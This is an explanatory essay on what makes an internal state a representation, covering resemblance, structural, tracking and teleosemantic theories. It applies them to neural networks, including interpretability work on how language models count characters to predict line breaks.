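# What makes an internal state a representation: resemblance, tracking, exemplification and inferential accounts

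## What does it mean to say that an internal state represents something?

A representation is a thing that is about something else. A road map is about a stretch of country, a thermometer reading is about the temperature of a room, and the sentence "roses are red" is about flowers and their colour. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the same word for states inside a system, such as a pattern of firing in a rat's brain that goes with the rat's position, or a list of numbers halfway through an artificial neural network. Nobody decided what those states are about, so it is not obvious that they are about anything. Philosophers who think they are about something disagree over why. Some point to a resemblance between the state and the thing it stands for, others to the causes that make the state vary with that thing, others to properties that the state itself displays, and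 others to the inferences it supports. Some philosophers also think the search for one underlying relation is a mistake.

The dispute matters outside philosophy because people who study neural networks often make claims of this kind, such as that a layer of an image classifier represents edges, fur or dogs' heads. Whether such a claim is true depends partly on the network and partly on what it means to represent something.

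### Vehicles, contents, targets and consumers

Most of the theories separate a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is how it represents the world as being. The vehicle of a written sentence is a row of ink marks. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that a representation has effects only through its vehicle, while its content gives the condition under which it is accurate. Her example is an adding machine. Someone enters 2 and 3, the machine goes into two physical states, and those states cause a third. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into numerals, which are the vehicles, and a second assigns each numeral a number, which is its content. The machine adds if the states that map to *n* and *m* cause a state that maps to *n* + *m*.

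The target of a representation is the thing in the world that it is about. The representation's content can be inaccurate about that target. For example, a street map of Lisbon that shows a tram line the city closed ten years ago still has Lisbon as its target, but part of its content is false.

A consumer is whatever uses the vehicle to do something. It may be a person with a map, but it need not be a person or understand anything. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of honeybees that dance when they return to the hive. A dance at 42.5 degrees from the vertical sends the watching bees off at 42.5 degrees from the direction of the sun, where there is nectar. The watching bees are the consumers, and they react to the dance in place of the nectar, which they cannot see from the hive. In most cases that interest psychologists, the consumer is a part of the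 same animal, downstream of the vehicle. Shea's own theory does not rely on a dedicated consumer, though he agrees that what happens downstream helps determine what a state represents.

### What makes a state a representation, and what fixes its content

A compass needle indicates magnetic north rather than, say, the nearest town because its position depends reliably on the magnetic field. The compass is a representational device because walkers use the needle to find out which way they are facing. Ramsey (2007) uses this example in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, to show that a person could know all about the magnetism and have no idea what a compass is for. A theory of content explains why the needle indicates north, but it does not yet explain what it is for something inside a physical system to do the job of representing. Ramsey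 calls the demand for that second explanation the job description challenge.

Ramsey thinks many theories in cognitive science call an inner state a representation without explaining how it functions as one. He compares this to a biologist who calls a structure in the body a pump but explains only that it absorbs a certain chemical. The biologist may be right about everything the structure does, but absorbing a chemical makes it a sponge, while a pump has to move material from one place to another. Similarly, these theories describe an inner state that switches on when a certain stimulus arrives and passes an effect along, and they call it a representation of the stimulus. By that standard, there would be representations nearly everywhere. The computer scientist Allen Newell once proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then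 depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes a cold beer as input and what it does next depends on what else he has eaten, but the beer does not designate that other food.

The challenge is hard because theorists can also fail in the opposite way. A theorist who explains the inner state by saying that another part of the brain reads it has assumed a reader, and reading is what needed explaining. Ramsey concluded in 2007 that older theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, could avoid both errors, but that newer ones mostly could not, including those based on the connectionist networks from which today's neural networks descend. His conclusion can hardly settle the question for systems built since then, but the objection behind it applies to them directly, because the fact that a unit responds to dogs does not show that it represents dogs.

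Ward (2026) extends Ramsey's challenge to directive states, which steer a system toward an outcome instead of describing how things are, and argues that such a state is a representation only if it can contribute to its outcome through different kinds of behaviour. Shea treats Ramsey's question and the question of content together, and offers conditions meant to answer both. He may be right that a finished theory will do so, but researchers studying neural networks often have evidence about only one of the two questions. They may find that some activity inside a network correlates with a property of the input without knowing whether the network uses it, or find a component the network clearly needs without knowing what it represents.

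### Minds and scientific models

The theories come from two bodies of philosophy that developed around different examples. The first concerns mental states. The word "cat" means cats because it makes people think of cats, but, as Shea points out, this kind of explanation doesn't work for thoughts themselves. If a thought got its meaning from an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end. In a passage that Ramsey quotes, Daniel Dennett argued that a representation needs a user with beliefs and goals, so psychology needs little people in the head, but explaining the mind by appeal to them is circular. Dennett thought psychology could avoid the circle by breaking the little person down into stupider and stupider parts. Philosophers in this debate therefore mostly try to explain representation without relying on any notion of meaning, understanding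 or purpose that they have not already explained in physical or biological terms.

The other debate concerns scientific models, such as the liquid-drop model of the nucleus, a weather map, or a set of equations for predators and prey. These models have users, and many of the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) make the user's intentions and purposes part of what representing is. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen go furthest. On their view, a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does, and the hard question, left to the philosophy of mind, is how that person's thoughts could be about Madagascar. The usual objection is that the stipulation teaches the diners nothing about Madagascar. If the pepper mill represented Mozambique and the shaker sat to its right, they might infer that Madagascar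 lies to the east, but that takes more than stipulating what the shaker represents.

So an account of models can assume a scientist who picks the target and decides which aspects of the model count and how to translate them into claims about the world. A brain or a network has no scientist inside it to do this, unless one brings back Dennett's little people. It is just as hard to apply theories of mental content to models, because many of those theories rest on natural selection or on an animal's history of learning, and a model that a physicist sketched this morning has neither. Ramsey borrows Charles Peirce's division of signs into icons, which resemble their objects, indices, which depend on them causally, and symbols, which stand for them by convention. He argues that only icons can function as representations inside a mechanism. Philosophers who base their theories of content on causal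 dependence would disagree.

Neural networks don't fit easily into either debate. People choose the training data and read the outputs, so a network's inputs and outputs have users, but nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in between. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, raises doubts about whether the best theories of biological representation fully apply. Most current systems have no direct causal contact with the world, only with texts and photographs that people made, and it is unclear whether training is the right sort of selection to give an inner state a function. The speaker thinks that those theories might still apply with important changes, but that nobody yet knows how large the changes would have to be.

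### Six tests for a theory

Philosophers in both debates judge a theory by whether it can handle certain cases, above all misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but it still represented the atom. In psychology, errors also help explain behavior. Shea describes a man who arrives on the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has gone because he had the time wrong by fifteen minutes. Ramsey thinks that if a theory implied that an inner state could never be in error, we would conclude that it was a theory of something other than representation.

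Determinate content is a second requirement, and error depends on it. The brain state that makes a frog flick its tongue at passing flies might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the state represents a fly, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing, so until something fixes the content there is no fact about whether the frog got it wrong. Egan treats this link between the two requirements as constitutive. The best-known form of the worry about indeterminate content is the disjunction problem, that a state triggered by both flies and pellets might mean "fly or pellet". Shea requires content to be only as precise as the explanation of success and failure needs.

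A theory also has to get the direction of representation right. A photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. The theory should also address cases where the target doesn't exist, such as physicists' models of the ether and people's thoughts about unicorns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for theories on which a model without a target is not strictly a representation.

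The remaining two tests are surrogative reasoning, which comes from work on scientific models, and explanatory work, which comes from the philosophy of mind. Surrogative reasoning, Chris Swoyer's term, means reasoning about a target by reasoning about its representation, as when a doctor studies an X-ray to learn about a bone. Any account of scientific models has to explain how this is possible. Under the second test, calling a state a representation should help explain what the system does, and Ramsey insists that it must help *because* the state is a representation. A theorist who called viruses "representations" would still have a good explanation of disease, but representation would play no part in it.

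It would be unfair to hold every theory to all six equally strictly. No scientist reasons with a pattern of firing in a rat's brain, and nobody expects a model of the solar system to explain its own behaviour.

### What there is inside a neural network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero. Under this rule, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 1 outputs 6 − 1 = 5. If it receives 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the final outputs come closer to the desired ones.

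For any one input, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers called the layer's activation. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and researchers often study directions in that space, which amount to weighted combinations of units. If pictures with more fur produce points further along a certain direction, researchers may call that direction a feature for fur. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes two well-known papers to show that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network (the vehicle) and for the property in the picture that it detects (the content). Here, "feature" always means the vehicle.

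Researchers have two basic tools for studying features, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as fur, from the activations alone. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about fur, but the network itself may not use that information. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change the activations, for example by pushing them along the supposed fur direction, and see whether the output changes.

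### Three things that researchers call representations

Machine learning researchers use "representation" loosely. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe it as any internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. They accept this usage in engineering but object to drawing philosophical conclusions from it. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who found that as networks grow larger and better, they become more alike in which inputs they encode as similar. Huh and colleagues conjectured that the networks are all approaching a description of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren answer that two networks can encode the same similarities without this settling what any state in either network is about. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, in which much of the measured agreement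 disappeared after a correction for the accidental matches that larger networks produce.

An activation pattern is only one of the things called a representation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes this functional sense, in which a representation is a mechanism with some effect on behaviour, from a relational sense, in which a whole trained network represents part of the world much as a scientist's model does. Duede argues that trained networks do represent in the relational sense, because people take the numbers that go in and come out to stand for things like heights in centimetres or points per game. He is much more doubtful that the network's internal parts each represent something. Nearly every term of an ordinary regression equation corresponds to something in the world. Physicists have also modelled the flow of fluids with a lattice gas,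 in which time moves in jumps and everything sits on a flat grid. Most of its parts match nothing in a real fluid, yet it gets the large-scale flow right. Duede thinks trained networks are more like the lattice gas. On the evidence he had in 2023, he saw no good general reason to read individual units and weights as standing for individual aspects of the world.

An explanation of a network is also a representation, whether it is a circuit diagram, a paragraph of prose or a picture with the decisive pixels marked, and its target is the network. Duede calls an interpretation model-directed when it aims to make sense of how a network arrives at its outputs, and world-directed when it concerns what the network models. A network and an explanation of it can differ in accuracy. For example, a classifier that labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow in the picture will often misidentify animals,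 but an explanation that mentions the snow correctly describes how the classifier works.

### A robot and its dial

A simple machine can show where the theories disagree. A robot runs along a straight track with ten stations, numbered 0 to 9. It starts at station 0 with its dial at 0. Each full turn of the drive wheel moves the robot forward one station and, through a gear, advances the dial by one. An operator sets a destination, and a switch cuts the motor when the dial reading matches it. On an ordinary run to station 7, the wheel turns seven times, the dial reaches 7, and the robot stops at its destination.

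One day grease on the rail makes the wheel slip for one turn, so the dial advances while the robot stays where it is. After seven turns the dial reads 7 and the switch cuts the motor, but the robot is at station 6.

The dial's position is the vehicle and the switch is its consumer. If the content concerns the station, the dial is off by one, and that error explains why the robot stopped short. If the content concerns turns of the wheel, the dial correctly shows seven, and something else must explain the short stop, perhaps the designer's assumption that turns and stations would always match. The physical facts are the same on both readings, and a mechanic who knew them all could have predicted where the robot would stop without choosing between the two. An engineer might also watch the dial and take it to show the station. The robot would run the same way without her, and philosophers disagree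 about whether her interpretation affects what the dial represents.

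## Can a state represent something by resembling it?

One of the oldest theories of representation, which goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, holds that one thing represents another by resembling it. A portrait looks like its sitter, and a globe is round like the earth. The theory also makes surrogative reasoning easy to understand. If a scale model of a bridge sways the way the bridge does, an engineer can test the model in a wind tunnel to learn how the bridge will behave in a storm.

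### Plain similarity

Nelson Goodman objected that similarity has the wrong logical properties to explain representation. It is symmetric, so it cannot explain why a photograph represents an aeroplane's wing but the wing does not represent the photograph, since each resembles the other equally. It is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, and most things do not represent themselves. Some theorists, following the psychologist Amos Tversky, define similarity so that A can be more similar to B than B is to A, but on their definitions everything still resembles itself. A simpler difficulty is that any two things are similar in some respect, just as a salt shaker and Madagascar are both bigger than a pea.

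The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why counting only similarities in relevant respects and to a relevant degree is still not enough. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the trail does not represent him, however good the likeness. Misrepresentation is also a problem, because if a portrait has to resemble its sitter in the relevant respects to represent him at all, then a bad enough portrait is not a portrait of him. Physicists' models of the ether also cannot resemble the ether, because it does not exist.

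Ronald Giere answered that a scientist represents something with a model by proposing, for some purpose, that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. The engineer might propose that the model and the bridge sway in the same pattern, without proposing anything about their colour. If she is wrong, the model misrepresents the bridge but still represents it. Giere's account also explains why the model represents the bridge and not the other way round, because she uses the model to find out about the bridge. Models of the ether are still a problem, since it is hard to see how anyone could propose that a model is similar to something that does not exist.

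Giere's account is a sensible description of what engineers do, but it implies that the engineer makes the model a representation by proposing her hypothesis, and that similarity only determines whether the model is accurate. Giere also allowed that models can probably represent in other ways. There is no such user inside a brain or a network, so if resemblance is to explain how an internal state represents, something other than a user's intentions must determine which resemblances count.

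### Shared structure

Philosophers of mind usually look for a resemblance more abstract than shared shape, since nothing in a rat's head is shaped like a maze. In this kind of resemblance, relations among the internal states (the vehicles) mirror relations among the things they represent (the targets). On a piano, for example, one key lies to the left of another exactly when its note is lower, so the order of the keys in space matches the order of the notes in pitch.

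Mathematicians describe this kind of match with structures. A structure is a set of objects together with some relations on them, and for this purpose a relation is just a list of which objects stand in it to which. Take a set of vehicles with a relation *R* and a set of targets with a relation *S*. An isomorphism is a mapping *f* that pairs each vehicle with a different target, leaves no target out, and satisfies the following condition for all vehicles *x* and *y*:

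*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

A homomorphism has to meet a weaker condition: if *R*(*x*, *y*), then *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)). Several vehicles may share a target, and some targets may have no vehicle. If a piano builder gave two neighbouring keys the same note, the keys and the notes would no longer be isomorphic, but there would still be a homomorphism, because no key would have a higher note than a key to its right. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory gives up an earlier definition based on a form of isomorphism and accepts that homomorphism is better, because there is no reason to forbid a system from having two vehicles with the same content.

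Isomorphism has most of the same problems as plain similarity. It is symmetric and reflexive, and a map that puts one street in the wrong place is not isomorphic to the city. Very different things can also share a mathematical structure, as a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit do. Anything isomorphic to one is then isomorphic to the other, so isomorphism alone does not determine which of them a state represents.

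### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more serious problem in a reply to Bertrand Russell. He showed that saying two things share a structure tells us almost nothing unless we also specify which relations we mean.

Suppose a line has three stations, 0, 1 and 2. The relation "comes before" holds for the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). Any three objects can serve as vehicles, and they can be paired one-to-one with the stations in any way. For example, a candle could go with station 0, a shoe with station 1 and a teaspoon with station 2. We can then define a relation *R* on the vehicles so that *R*(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when *x*'s station comes before *y*'s. *R* consists of the pairs (candle, shoe), (candle, teaspoon) and (shoe, teaspoon). This definition makes the pairing an isomorphism between the vehicles ordered by *R* and the stations ordered by "comes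 before".

The proof works whatever the objects are and however they are paired. There are six ways to pair three vehicles with three stations, and the rule produces a matching relation for each. It would do the same for a million vehicles and a million targets. So if any relation counts, saying that a rat's brain states mirror the layout of a maze means only that the rat has enough brain states to pair a different one with each place in the maze.

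*R* seems like a cheat because it depends on the stations, not on what the three objects are like. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who defend a structural theory of mental representation, therefore require the mirroring relations among the vehicles to be physical. That excludes arbitrary lists of pairs, but any two neurons are physically related in many ways. One may be larger than the other, fire faster, lie nearer the ear and have more connections. With so many relations, some will mirror something by accident.

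Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, applied structural theories, including O'Brien and Opie's, to small artificial networks. In networks that classified colours, the arrangement of internal states consistently matched how people judge colours to be related. In networks that recognised faces, the arrangement varied from one network to another and did not always match people's judgements of which faces look alike. The colour result is encouraging for O'Brien and Opie, but a match with human judgements does not by itself show that the networks use the matching relations.

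### Correspondence that a system uses

Most philosophers who base representation on structure now add that the system must exploit the correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) finds broad agreement on this, though the details differ. Robert Cummins held that a representation's structure fixes its content, while the system's use of it fixes its target. On his account, a system makes an error when it applies a representation to a target that the representation doesn't match. O'Brien and Opie rely on how the system interprets its vehicles, by which they mean how the vehicles affect its behaviour. Shea requires the correspondence to help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks, and he allows that other vehicles represent through correlation instead.

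Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, define exploitation causally. A system exploits the similarity between its vehicles and their target if intervening on the degree of similarity would change how well the system performs. A more accurate internal map would make the system more successful, and a less accurate one would make it less so. The test comes from James Woodward's theory of causation, and it requires the intervention to affect performance only through the similarity. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect the relationship to hold only up to a point, because a map with too much detail takes more resources to make and use than its benefits justify.

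Their example, like nearly everyone else's, is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells. Each place cell fires mostly when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots have strong excitatory connections, so they tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning that Williams cites, the rat can also use this network "offline", when the cells are not simply responding to where it is. In a simple version, activity starts at the cell for the food's location and spreads along the connections. If it reaches the cell for the rat's location in three steps through one chain of cells and in five through another, the rat takes the route that matches the shorter chain.

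The example shows how exploitation deals with Newman's objection. Of all the relations among the cells, the planning process uses only the connections, so the rat would find its way just as well if two cells swapped positions but kept their connections. The account also explains error. If someone blocks a corridor overnight, the cells for its two ends stay strongly connected, and a rat that heads for the corridor in the morning is relying on an inaccurate map. The account also gets the direction of representation right, because the rat uses its cells to get around the maze, not the reverse. It has less to offer when the target does not exist, since there is then no correspondence to exploit.

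Whether a set of connections between cells gets the rat to its food depends on the maze as well as on the connections. The same rat will do worse in a rearranged maze, although nothing in its brain has changed. This supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who hold that the similarity itself makes a causal difference, and counts against the suspicion that only the cells do. But a new wall can slow a rat down just by being in its way, so the fair comparison is with a rat that has already learned the new layout.

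It is less certain that real brains contain such maps. *Neural representations unobserved* (2023) argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neuronal activity at any scale. If so, place cells illustrate what a structural representation would be like but are not a confirmed case of one.

### Do thermostats represent temperature?

Many philosophers adopted structural theories partly because the theories seemed to meet Ramsey's job description challenge, which he thinks mere detectors fail. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argued that structural representations do no better, because they function just as detectors do. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, claims that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding definition of a structural representation.

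A thermostat shows how a detector might represent something by resembling it. The metal strip inside it bends further as the room warms up, so the order of its curvatures matches the order of temperatures, and the thermostat keeps the room comfortable only because of this correspondence. If exploiting a correspondence is enough for representation, the strip represents the temperature. Facchin thinks such a strip is just a link in a causal chain, like the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers put pins in guns for that reason, but nobody thinks guns contain representations. If the definition covers parts like these, it leaves out what is special about representing.

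Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply to Morgan that similarity of structure matters to how a structural representation works but not to how a detector works. This is convincing for the simplest thermostats. If a thermostat switches the furnace off at 20 degrees, the strip has to touch a contact at 20 degrees and not before. It makes no difference whether the strip bends more at 12 degrees than at 8. But some heaters give out more heat the colder the room is. A heater like that uses the whole order of curvatures, so similarity of structure can matter even in a device that simple.

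They also reply that a detector only reacts to its surroundings, whereas a system with an internal model partly controls its use of the model, as the rat does when it plans a route before setting off. This separates the rat from the heater, but only by how they use their vehicles, and a rat could control its use of vehicles that didn't resemble anything. It seems more reasonable to accept that the heater has a very simple structural representation and that the rat's map differs from it in degree, since the rat uses many more relations and can use them when it is far from the places concerned. This makes representations common, and Ramsey would object that an engineer can explain the heater without mentioning them.

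### The robot's dial

The order of the readings on the robot's dial matches the order of the stations, but the robot does not use that order, because its switch only checks whether the reading equals the setting. Suppose someone jumbles the numbers on the dial, so that it reads 4 at station 1 and 9 at station 2, and gives the operator a conversion table. She can still stop the robot at station 2 by setting 9, because only the pairing of readings with stations matters. Under Mallory's distinction, the dial is at most an analogue representation, in which a system of vehicles mirrors the structure of what it represents. In a structural representation, some operation also uses the relations among the vehicles.

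A different controller could subtract the dial reading from the setting, then drive the robot forward if the result is positive and backward if it is negative. With the robot at station 5 and the setting at 2, the result is −3 and the robot backs up. If the prankster jumbled this dial, the robot would often set off in the wrong direction. With this controller, the robot exploits the order of the readings, so its dial meets the condition for structural representation.

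Structure alone also can't make the dial wrong after the wheel slips on the greasy rail, because the readings still mirror the order of the stations perfectly when each is paired with the station one below it. The dial is wrong only if 7 stands for station 7, and the best reason to think it does is that this pairing explains why the robot reaches its destination on ordinary days. But the dial also mirrors turns of the wheel. A theorist who says that it represents stations rather than turns has to say that the robot's task is to reach stations, and explaining what gives it that task requires an account of functions such as Shea's.

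### How a language model breaks lines

Researchers have found many correspondences between the activations of language models and things such as places, dates and colours, but they have less often shown that a model uses one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a correspondence between its activations and the number of characters in a line of text. They work at Anthropic, which made the model.

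Some of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed width. To continue it correctly, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and isn't given their lengths in characters. In one of the researchers' examples, a line could hold 50 characters and already had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so the model had to break the line.

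The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages, which lie along a curve that twists through those six dimensions. The curve is one-dimensional, like a bent wire, and the count increases from one end to the other. The model has a similar curve for the line's width, which it computes from the earlier lines.

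Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the count with the line width using attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head transforms the activations at two positions in the text, which are lists of numbers, and takes their dot product by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For lists of a fixed overall size, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. Some heads rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full.

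A simplified version shows why the shape of the curve matters. In this version, the counts and widths lie on a circle of radius 1, with two degrees for each character. The dot product of two points on the circle is the cosine of the angle between them. To detect that eight characters remain, a head can turn every count forward by 16 degrees. A count of 42 then moves from 84 to 100 degrees, where a width of 50 lies, and the dot product is 1. A count of 20 ends up 44 degrees short of that width, and the dot product is about 0.72. The same turn works for a count of 72 on an 80-character line. If the model instead stored each number as a distance along a straight line, the dot product would be the count times the width. That would be 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, but 5,760 for a count of 72 and a width of 80, so no fixed threshold would pick out the cases in which eight characters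 remain.

The real curve bends more than a circle, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. The model also uses several heads with different offsets, because a single head may respond almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary would rank a random line-break case above a random case without a break 91 percent of the time.

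When the researchers deleted the six-dimensional count at an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Replacing the count of 42 in the "aluminum" example with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found a kind of optical illusion using the characters @@, which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. When they put @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. The natural explanation is that the model misrepresented the line's length. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

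The curve corresponds to the number of characters and, more roughly, to the number of tokens, because the heads that build up the count start from the number of tokens and an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Williams warns that a correspondence with one structure may be a by-product of a correspondence with another that better explains what the system does. Here the number of characters explains it better, because the lines wrap after a fixed number of characters, however many tokens they contain.

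All this is a chain of causes, and Facchin could still describe it that way. But a single rotation works for every line width because the spacing along the curve of counts matches the spacing along the curve of widths. A list of separate detectors, one for each count, would not explain why a single rotation is enough.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came close to carrying out Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model whose activations for different character counts lie along a curve like a helix. On average, the model missed the correct place for a line break by 13.5 characters. They trained it only to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its line breaks, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. This is some evidence that a closer correspondence makes the model more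 successful, but the training also changed other things inside the model. When the researchers copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters.

The copying is the cleaner intervention by Woodward's standard, and its small effect suggests that most of the improvement did not come from the tidier curve. Ordinary training on line breaks is further evidence for this. It cut the error to 4.6 characters, but the share of variation in the relevant activations that the ideal helix explained rose only from 69 to 73 percent, compared with 93 percent after the geometric training. The model still depends on the curve, because deleting it made the errors much larger. Perhaps the original curve was already accurate enough for the rest of the network to use, which would fit Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's view that more similarity helps only up to a point.

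T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2, an older model that is also bad at breaking lines. Its largest version got 19.7 percent of line breaks right, while a much smaller Pythia model got 63.8 percent. These are only correlations, and imperfect ones. A linear probe recovered the count poorly from one Gemma 3 model, although the models in that family got 64 to 75 percent of breaks right.

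Mallory gives a general reason to expect structural representation in models with attention. Attention heads compute dot products between activations, so the relations between those activations can affect what the model does next. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into a single running list of numbers, and Mallory finds no operation in them that compares one word's activations with another's. Any correspondence in those relations would then go unused, like the order of the numbers on the robot's original dial. Claude 3.5 Haiku's comparison of count with width fits this argument well. Its final decision fits less well, because a flat boundary between two cases requires only ordinary weights, which recurrent networks also have. A network without attention can therefore still use the geometry of its activations, though attention adds a flexible way to use relations between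 activations at different points in a text.

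## Can a state represent something by tracking it?

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe used an example like this in 1977 to argue that representation depends on causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* begins its history of recent causal theories with his paper. Causal relations also don't depend on an interpreter, so the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Tracking accounts apply this idea to internal states, holding that what a state represents depends on what it reliably varies with, or on what it has the function of varying with.

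### Dogs, and horses at dusk

In 1981 Fred Dretske tried to make the idea precise using information theory. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal, is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, so if smoke carries the information that there is a fire, there is a fire.

Suppose that over a year a sheep sees 100 dogs and, at dusk, 100 horses. A certain state in its brain fires for 95 of the dogs, for 5 of the horses and for nothing else. The probability of a dog, given that the state fires, is then

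*P*(dog | state) = 95 / (95 + 5) = 0.95.

This probability is less than 1, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a dog. It does carry the information that there is a dog or a horse at dusk, since that has a probability of 1. But if that is what the state represents, the sheep was right all 100 times, including the five times it ran from a horse. This is the disjunction problem, which got its name from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s.

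Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why it should be 0.95 rather than 0.949. The probability also depends on how many horses there are. If the sheep had met 1,900 horses at dusk and reacted to the same share of them, 95 horses would have triggered the state and the probability of a dog would have been only 0.5, even though the sheep was no different. We also can't choose whichever content is most probable given the state, because "dog or horse at dusk" can never be less probable than "dog".

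We could reverse the probability and use the chance that the state fires given each candidate. That chance is 0.95 for dogs, 0.05 for horses at dusk, and 100 out of 200, or 0.5, for the two together. Dogs score highest, so this version solves the disjunction problem. But it runs into the distance problem, the problem of determining which link in the causal chain the state represents. Light from the dog forms a pattern on the sheep's retina, and the pattern triggers the state. If the pattern triggers it every time, the pattern scores 1, which is higher than the dog's score, so on this version the state represents the retinal pattern rather than the dog.

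Roche and Sober tested eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distance problem, but none solved both. This is a good reason to think that a tracking account needs something besides probabilities and causes, though it doesn't rule out tracking accounts in general.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a common usage in machine learning on which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. They think this usage is fine for some research, such as comparing how different layers encode an input, but gives no way to identify mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip her view left to right will reach to the left for a cup on her right. Her visual states still carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so the amount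 of information can't show that she is the one misrepresenting where it is.

Dretske's own solution in 1981 was to let a period of learning fix the content. A teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the state while the animal is learning, and anything else that triggers it later is a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which an animal stops learning. This is less of a problem for a neural network, since its developers usually stop adjusting its weights at a definite time. Fodor also objected that if a horse had come by at dusk during the lessons, it would have triggered the state too, so perhaps the animal learned to detect anything that is either a dog or a horse at dusk. This objection does apply to networks. One could reply that the people labelling the training pictures would have labelled a picture of a horse at dusk "horse", but then the content depends on what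 those people meant.

### Fodor's one-way dependence

Fodor's alternative relies on how a state's causes depend on one another. Horses at dusk trigger the sheep's state only because they look like dogs and dogs trigger it, so if dogs no longer triggered it, horses wouldn't either. But a sheep with better night vision might stop reacting to horses while still reacting to dogs. On Fodor's theory, the state means "dog" because it is a law that dogs cause it, and anything else causes it only because of that law, which doesn't depend on those other causes. This dependence has to hold in the present. Otherwise, when a dog salivates at a bell because it used to hear the bell at mealtimes, its saliva would mean "food".

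Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode can also trigger a brain state, and would still do so if dogs no longer did. Since an electrode could probably trigger almost any brain state, hardly any would pass Fodor's test. Neural networks have the same problem, because researchers often set activations by hand.

This account also faces the distance problem. If dogs could trigger the state through only one pattern on the retina, their effect on the state would depend on the pattern's effect and not the reverse, so the state would mean the pattern. If dogs can trigger it through many sights and sounds, there may be no single law on which all the others depend. Finally, it is hard to explain why the effect of horses depends on the effect of dogs without saying that the sheep mistakes horses for dogs, which assumes that the state already means "dog".

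### The frog and its functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) covers teleosemantics, a different family of replies in which a state's function determines its content. On the usual view, the function of a biological trait is whatever earlier traits of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can't pump. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so an error is a failure to perform that function.

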